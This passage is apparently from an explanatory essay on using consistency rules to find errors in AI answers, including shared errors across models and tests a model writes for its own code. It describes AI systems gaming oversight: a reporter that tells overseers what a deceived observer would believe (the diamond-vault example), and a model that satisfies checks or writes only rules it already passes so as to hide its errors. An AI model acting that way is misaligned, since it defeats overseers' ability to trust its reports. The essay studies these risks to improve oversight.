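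Compiler testers use similar arguments when they rewrite a program in a way that should not affect its results. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) calls the argument that such a rewrite preserves meaning "a small theorem" about the programming language. The testers do not need to know what the program will output.

Proof requires a formally defined subject, such as the rules of chess or a programming language. No comparable definition exists for when two forecasting questions in ordinary English mean the same thing. The prover can also be wrong. SQLSolver accepted a proof that one comparison between true-or-false values is always false, although it is true when both values are true.

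Even a proved rule can cause false alarms if someone misreads the problem. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* covers language models that turn written planning problems into mathematical ones. The researchers used optimisation theory to derive tests, such as checking that a larger budget never makes the best plan worse. The tests flagged none of 326 correct solutions when the researchers had a formal description of each problem.

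In practice, a language model has to work out from the text which number is the budget and which is a cost. On one benchmark, the tests flagged 155 solutions whose final answers were correct. Only 23.2% of these flags revealed a defect in the structure of the solution, and most of the others came from misreadings of the problem. The theorem was correct every time, but it did not apply to the model's interpretation of the text.

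### Strict and loose rules

The same researchers compared their strict tests with a looser one. The looser test cuts a limit in the problem to a thousandth of its size and flags the solution if the best result changes by less than 5%, since the model may have ignored the limit. But a correct solution can also fail this test. If a warehouse can hold a million crates but the available trucks can deliver only 100, cutting the warehouse's capacity to 1,000 doesn't change the best result.

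The looser test flagged 54.9% of the correct solutions. The researchers proved that adjusting the threshold cannot solve the problem, because any threshold above zero allows false alarms, and at zero the test never flags anything. Their strict tests avoided these false alarms but detected only 56.1% of the main kinds of error the researchers had planted.

Fluri and colleagues expect that loose rules, which have exceptions, may become necessary as models improve and their mistakes become harder to find. Humans or trustworthy models would then have to review the violations. This work would grow as models improve, because reviewers would find fewer real errors among the false alarms. To save effort, the researchers who tested the 36 language rules suggest starting with the largest discrepancies and the most reliable rules.

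People can still review some violations when the subject is beyond human skill. For example, they can tell whether two forecasting questions are equivalent even if they can't forecast the answer. For a loose rule, however, the reviewer may have to judge the answer itself. Suppose a chess engine lowers a player's score when that player gets an extra queen. A person can recognise the reason if it is an immediate stalemate, but may need a stronger engine to find a reason that lies 20 moves ahead. No stronger engine is available if the one being tested is already the strongest.

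A person could still check a simple explanation from the engine, such as a short sequence of forced moves that ends in stalemate. For a research plan, there may be no explanation that settles the question. If one model classifies the case as an exception to the rule and another classifies it as a wrong answer, the overseer has to decide which model to trust.

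## Whether a model can write rules that expose its own errors

If the model under test has more knowledge of a subject than any person or other model, an overseer might ask it to write the rules for its own test. Those rules can expose the model's errors only if it has knowledge that its answers don't reflect.

### Stating a rule and breaking it

Models often break rules that they can state. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked seven models to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology (*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they misjudged whether an example fitted it just over a quarter of the time, where guessing would fail half the time. They also failed 40% of the tasks that involved writing or editing an example. GPT-4o, for instance,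 correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme. A tester could have used GPT-4o's own explanation to show that its poem was wrong.

The share of errors that a model's own rules could expose varies a lot between models. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examines language models that play poker by estimating their chance of winning and comparing it with a threshold. In 33.4% of its errors, Haiku, a small Anthropic model, stated plausible numbers and the correct rule but announced a decision that did not follow from them. The figure for another model was 8.4%, and more than half of that model's errors came from bad estimates of its chance of winning, which it could not have detected by applying the rule more carefully.

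Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state their safety rules for 45 categories of harmful request, then tested them in separate conversations without showing them those rules. OpenAI's o4-mini followed its stated rules 80% of the time, GPT-4.1 about 55%, DeepSeek-V3.1 29% and Llama-3.3-70B about 25%. In most of the 14,072 violations, a model had stated that it would refuse every request in a category but complied with one. The figures are rough because they leave out 13 categories for which o4-mini stated no clear rule, and because the software counted a long reply as compliance unless it contained one of 48 refusal phrases.

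One rule that requires no knowledge of the subject is that a model should accept its own answer when asked whether it is correct. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered that 7 + 8 is 15 but then called "7+8=15" false. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, found that GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A model that approved everything would pass a simple version of this test, so on some tasks the researchers also asked for wrong answers, which the model should then reject.

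Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* that newer models still generate answers that they later judge to be wrong. But a rule requiring a model's probability of giving an answer to match its probability of judging that answer correct would be invalid. Asked for an example of a noble gas, a model will say helium much more often than oganesson, although both are correct.

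Rodriguez and colleagues correct for this by also asking the model for an incorrect answer. If p is the probability of an answer when the model is asked for a correct one, and p′ its probability when the model is asked for an incorrect one, the corrected score is

log p − log p′.

Suppose p is 0.5 and p′ is 0.005 for helium, while p is 0.001 and p′ is 0.00001 for oganesson. In both cases p is 100 times p′, so the two gases get the same score. The correction assumes that both probabilities rise by the same factor when an answer is more common.

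A model can also find many of its own programming errors by solving reworded versions of the same problem. Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, had GPT-4 write programs for 164 tasks, then reword each task five times and write a new program for each version. They flagged the original program if more than half of the new ones disagreed with it on at least one test input. This caught 18 of the 24 wrong programs and wrongly flagged 12 correct ones. Wang and Zhu, not GPT-4, supplied the rule that tasks with the same meaning should get programs that behave the same way.

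Using seven rewordings instead of five caught no more of the wrong programs. The test inputs may have been too weak to reveal some differences, but the result is also consistent with GPT-4 misunderstanding a few tasks the same way every time.

### Slips and misconceptions

Suppose a model makes 100 errors. Sixty are slips, where the model has information that contradicts its answer. The other 40 are misconceptions that also affect the rules it writes. If its rules catch 70% of the slips and 5% of the misconceptions, they find 42 + 2 = 44 of the 100 errors. But an overseer who tests the rules by planting slips in correct answers will measure a detection rate of 70%.

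This gap grows if training makes the model more careful without correcting what it believes:

| | Slips | Misconceptions | Errors found | Share of real errors found | Share of planted slips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 40 | 44 | 44% | 70% |
| After training removes 50 slips | 10 | 40 | 9 | 18% | 70% |

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true proportions for a model that exceeds human skill. Experiments on shared errors give some idea of how common misconceptions are.

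### Programs that fail together

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority's output. This works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

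Even the least reliable program was right on 99% of the tests. But the programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have by chance, and on two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program.

In one case, a program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the cases. Programs from the two universities had faults in common, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several with other programs. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would probably do little to reduce shared failures.

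In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, which gave 69 combinations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests.

| | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
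| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 126 | About 115 |

Changing the programming language made almost no difference to the shared failures. Each language had 419 tests that two or more programs failed. The three languages together had only 429, so the tests must have been nearly the same in each language. Changing the agent also made little difference. Among pairs of faulty programs by the same agent, 34 of 52 failed exactly the same tests, compared with 87 of 158 pairs by different agents.

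The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than necessary. For points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), a circle of radius 2 is big enough, while the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25.

Some obvious rules do not expose this mistake, because rotating the points or listing them in a different order does not change the faulty program's answer. The mistake does break the rule that if three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they must still fit after one of them moves into the triangle they form. Suppose the third point moves to (2, 0.25). The circle through the three points then has a radius of 8.125, so the faulty program would answer that the points fit inside a circle of radius 5 before the move but not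 after it.

A model that makes the circle mistake could still write this rule, because it follows from a general fact about shapes and does not depend on the formula for the circle. So a misconception does not always prevent a model from exposing its own error. But the model would first have to think of the rule, and if it then tested the rule with its own formula, it would find an apparent counterexample and might discard the rule.

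### Language models that share mistakes

Language models often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked wrong options at random. In a separate comparison of 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

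Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. This is discouraging for oversight, because the models best able to write rules for each other are also the most likely to share mistakes.

Some of this agreement could occur because one wrong option is especially tempting. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this by checking how often other models chose each wrong answer. The 38 models they tested still shared more errors than expected. To try to predict which pairs would share the fewest errors, they compressed two models' answers to open-ended questions together, as a computer compresses files, and treated the models as similar if the combined text compressed well.

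On ten other sets of questions, excess agreement averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning barely changed the average (0.141 and 0.139). Compression could therefore help an overseer choose a rule-writer with different misconceptions, though some shared errors are still likely.

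Models' errors can overlap even more in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Shared errors also distort the scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the standard for grading others. This method overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company, because it counted a wrong answer as correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake.

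Models can also favour their own work, which is why many researchers use a separate model for grading, as Kim and colleagues note. This matters when the same model writes the rules and investigates violations, as the testing agents for Python libraries do. If the model is also investigating its own answers, this preference could lead it to blame the rule rather than its answer.

### Tests of a model's own code

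Shared misconceptions are especially likely when a model tests code it has just written. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied this with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They collected incorrect programs that models had written and had models write tests either in the same conversation that had produced the faulty program or in a new one that included only the task description.

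The tests written after the code caught about 14% of the faults, while those written from the description alone caught about 25%. All five models did better without the code. Seeing it remained a disadvantage even when the models were asked to reason step by step or to check their tests afterwards. Adding the description for models that already had the code improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points, so they seem to have relied mainly on the code.

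The tests written from the description did not run more of the program, and they often triggered fewer of the faults. Their advantage probably came from more accurate expected outputs. A test can trigger a fault and still miss it if the model wrote the wrong expected output, just as a rule can miss an error that its writer also makes.

Even the better method missed three quarters of the faults. This figure overstates how hard ordinary bugs are to find, because Konstantinou and colleagues removed the easy ones and kept the hardest faulty program for each task. But other research also suggests that access to the code is only part of the problem. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that models' tests found more faults in model-written programs when the expected outputs came from a written specification, but still did not find them reliably.

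### Answers that are consistent but not true

Researchers have also tried to use consistency to find out what a model knows, whatever it says. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method called contrast-consistent search. It takes a yes-or-no question and makes two versions, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". A small classifier reads the model's internal activations for each version and produces two numbers between 0 and 1, p for "yes" and q for "no". Training adjusts the classifier to minimise

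(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term is the negation rule, and the second stops the classifier from satisfying it by answering 0.5 every time. Nobody has to supply a correct answer, so in principle the method could work on questions that no human can answer. Across six models and ten sets of questions, it was 4% more accurate on average than asking the models directly.

However, *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy these conditions just as well as truth. For example, a classifier could set p to 1 and q to 0 when the question mentions an animal, and p to 0 and q to 1 when it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the total penalty is zero, although the classifier has no information about the answer.

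This also happened in practice. When the researchers added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, the method tended to find which word was there instead of whether the review was positive. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it tended to find that opinion. The method's successes therefore depend on truth being a prominent feature of the model's activations, which the two conditions cannot guarantee.

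A particularly worrying possibility is that a model reports what a human would believe instead of the truth. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In their main example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal model of the vault might contain information about the theft, so its developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what that model contains.

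The developers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. A reporter that translates the system's knowledge honestly does well on those cases, but so does one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when that person has been deceived.

Consistency rules may not distinguish the two reporters. The second reporter can say that the diamond is in the vault, that nobody has stolen it, and that it will still be there in a minute if nobody enters. These answers are consistent because they all describe the scene a careful observer would believe in. An overseer who wrote more rules about diamonds and vaults would be checking more details of the same false scene.

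### A model that knows the rules

A rule becomes less useful if the model can satisfy it without answering more accurately. A chess engine could turn every pawnless board to a standard orientation before evaluating it, and so give all eight versions the same score. It would never break the rotation and reflection rule, even if it evaluated every board badly. Similarly, a forecaster could recognise negated questions, forecast the original event, and subtract the result from 1, without needing to see both questions in the same session.

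Such methods can still improve the answers. If the engine evaluated all eight versions of a board and averaged the scores, some of its errors would probably cancel out. But the average would keep any error that all eight scores share, and the overseer could no longer use the rule to find errors that differ between versions.

Training can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues trained the model Alpaca-30B on pairs of its own answers and judgements that agreed with each other. Its consistency rose from 60% to 93%, while its accuracy as a judge improved by only 6.3%. The quality of its answers improved by 16%, but an overseer who used consistency to measure progress would have greatly overestimated the improvement in its judgement. A prompt that made GPT-4's forecasts more consistent under negation showed no sign of making them more consistent under other rules.

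A model could also hide its errors by writing only rules that it already satisfies. All of these rules might be valid, so checking their validity would not reveal the problem.

### Keeping the rule-writer apart from the model

The most direct test of separating the rule writer from the tested model would collect the model's real errors and compare how many are caught by rules from that model, from a different model and from people. None of these studies does this, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

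Using a different model is the easiest option and the one researchers have tested most thoroughly, although mainly by measuring shared errors. Ron and colleagues also took majority votes within every possible group of three of their 48 programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million tests. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting removed most of the failures made by only one program in a group, but not the mistakes that two programs shared.

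Using a variety of models may help more with writing rules than with voting. In the study of Colombian law, at least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a lone correct model is outvoted. If only one model out of 15 proposes a valid rule that exposes an error, the overseer can still use the rule after confirming it. The overseer would collect rules from all the models, much as pooling several students' relations caught more faults than using one student's. Invalid rules would accumulate too, so this works best where someone can prove or easily check each rule.

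Another precaution is to finalize the rules before the rule-writer sees any answers. Konstantinou and colleagues tested a similar precaution, and the improvement from 14% to 25% suggests it is worthwhile. It stops the rule-writer from treating a particular answer as correct, but a model that misunderstands the task will still misunderstand it in a new conversation.

An overseer could also withhold some rules from the model's training. Researchers have found that training on one kind of consistency sometimes carries over to others. Li and colleagues' model, for example, became more consistent on writing styles that were not in its training. This does not show whether withheld rules would still reveal errors. The model might break those rules less often because it knows more, or because it has learned a general way to make its answers fit together. An overseer would need some questions with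 known answers to tell which.

Some rules also cannot be kept from the model. The laws of probability and the symmetries of chess appear in textbooks, so they are probably in the model's training data. The overseer can keep the test questions secret and ask them in separate sessions, but this helps less if the model recognises a negated question or a rotated board.

The remaining option is to take rules from a source outside any model, such as a specification, a mathematical theory or a person. In earlier software experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught far more bugs in short Python functions when it had a detailed specification than when it had only a brief request. But people who use the same source can still make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students did. The source can also be unclear. Knight and Leveson thought none of the students' shared faults came from the specification,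 which earlier researchers had used and corrected. Forty years later, Ron and colleagues traced some of the coding agents' failures to the same specification, which was ambiguous about how to compare angles.
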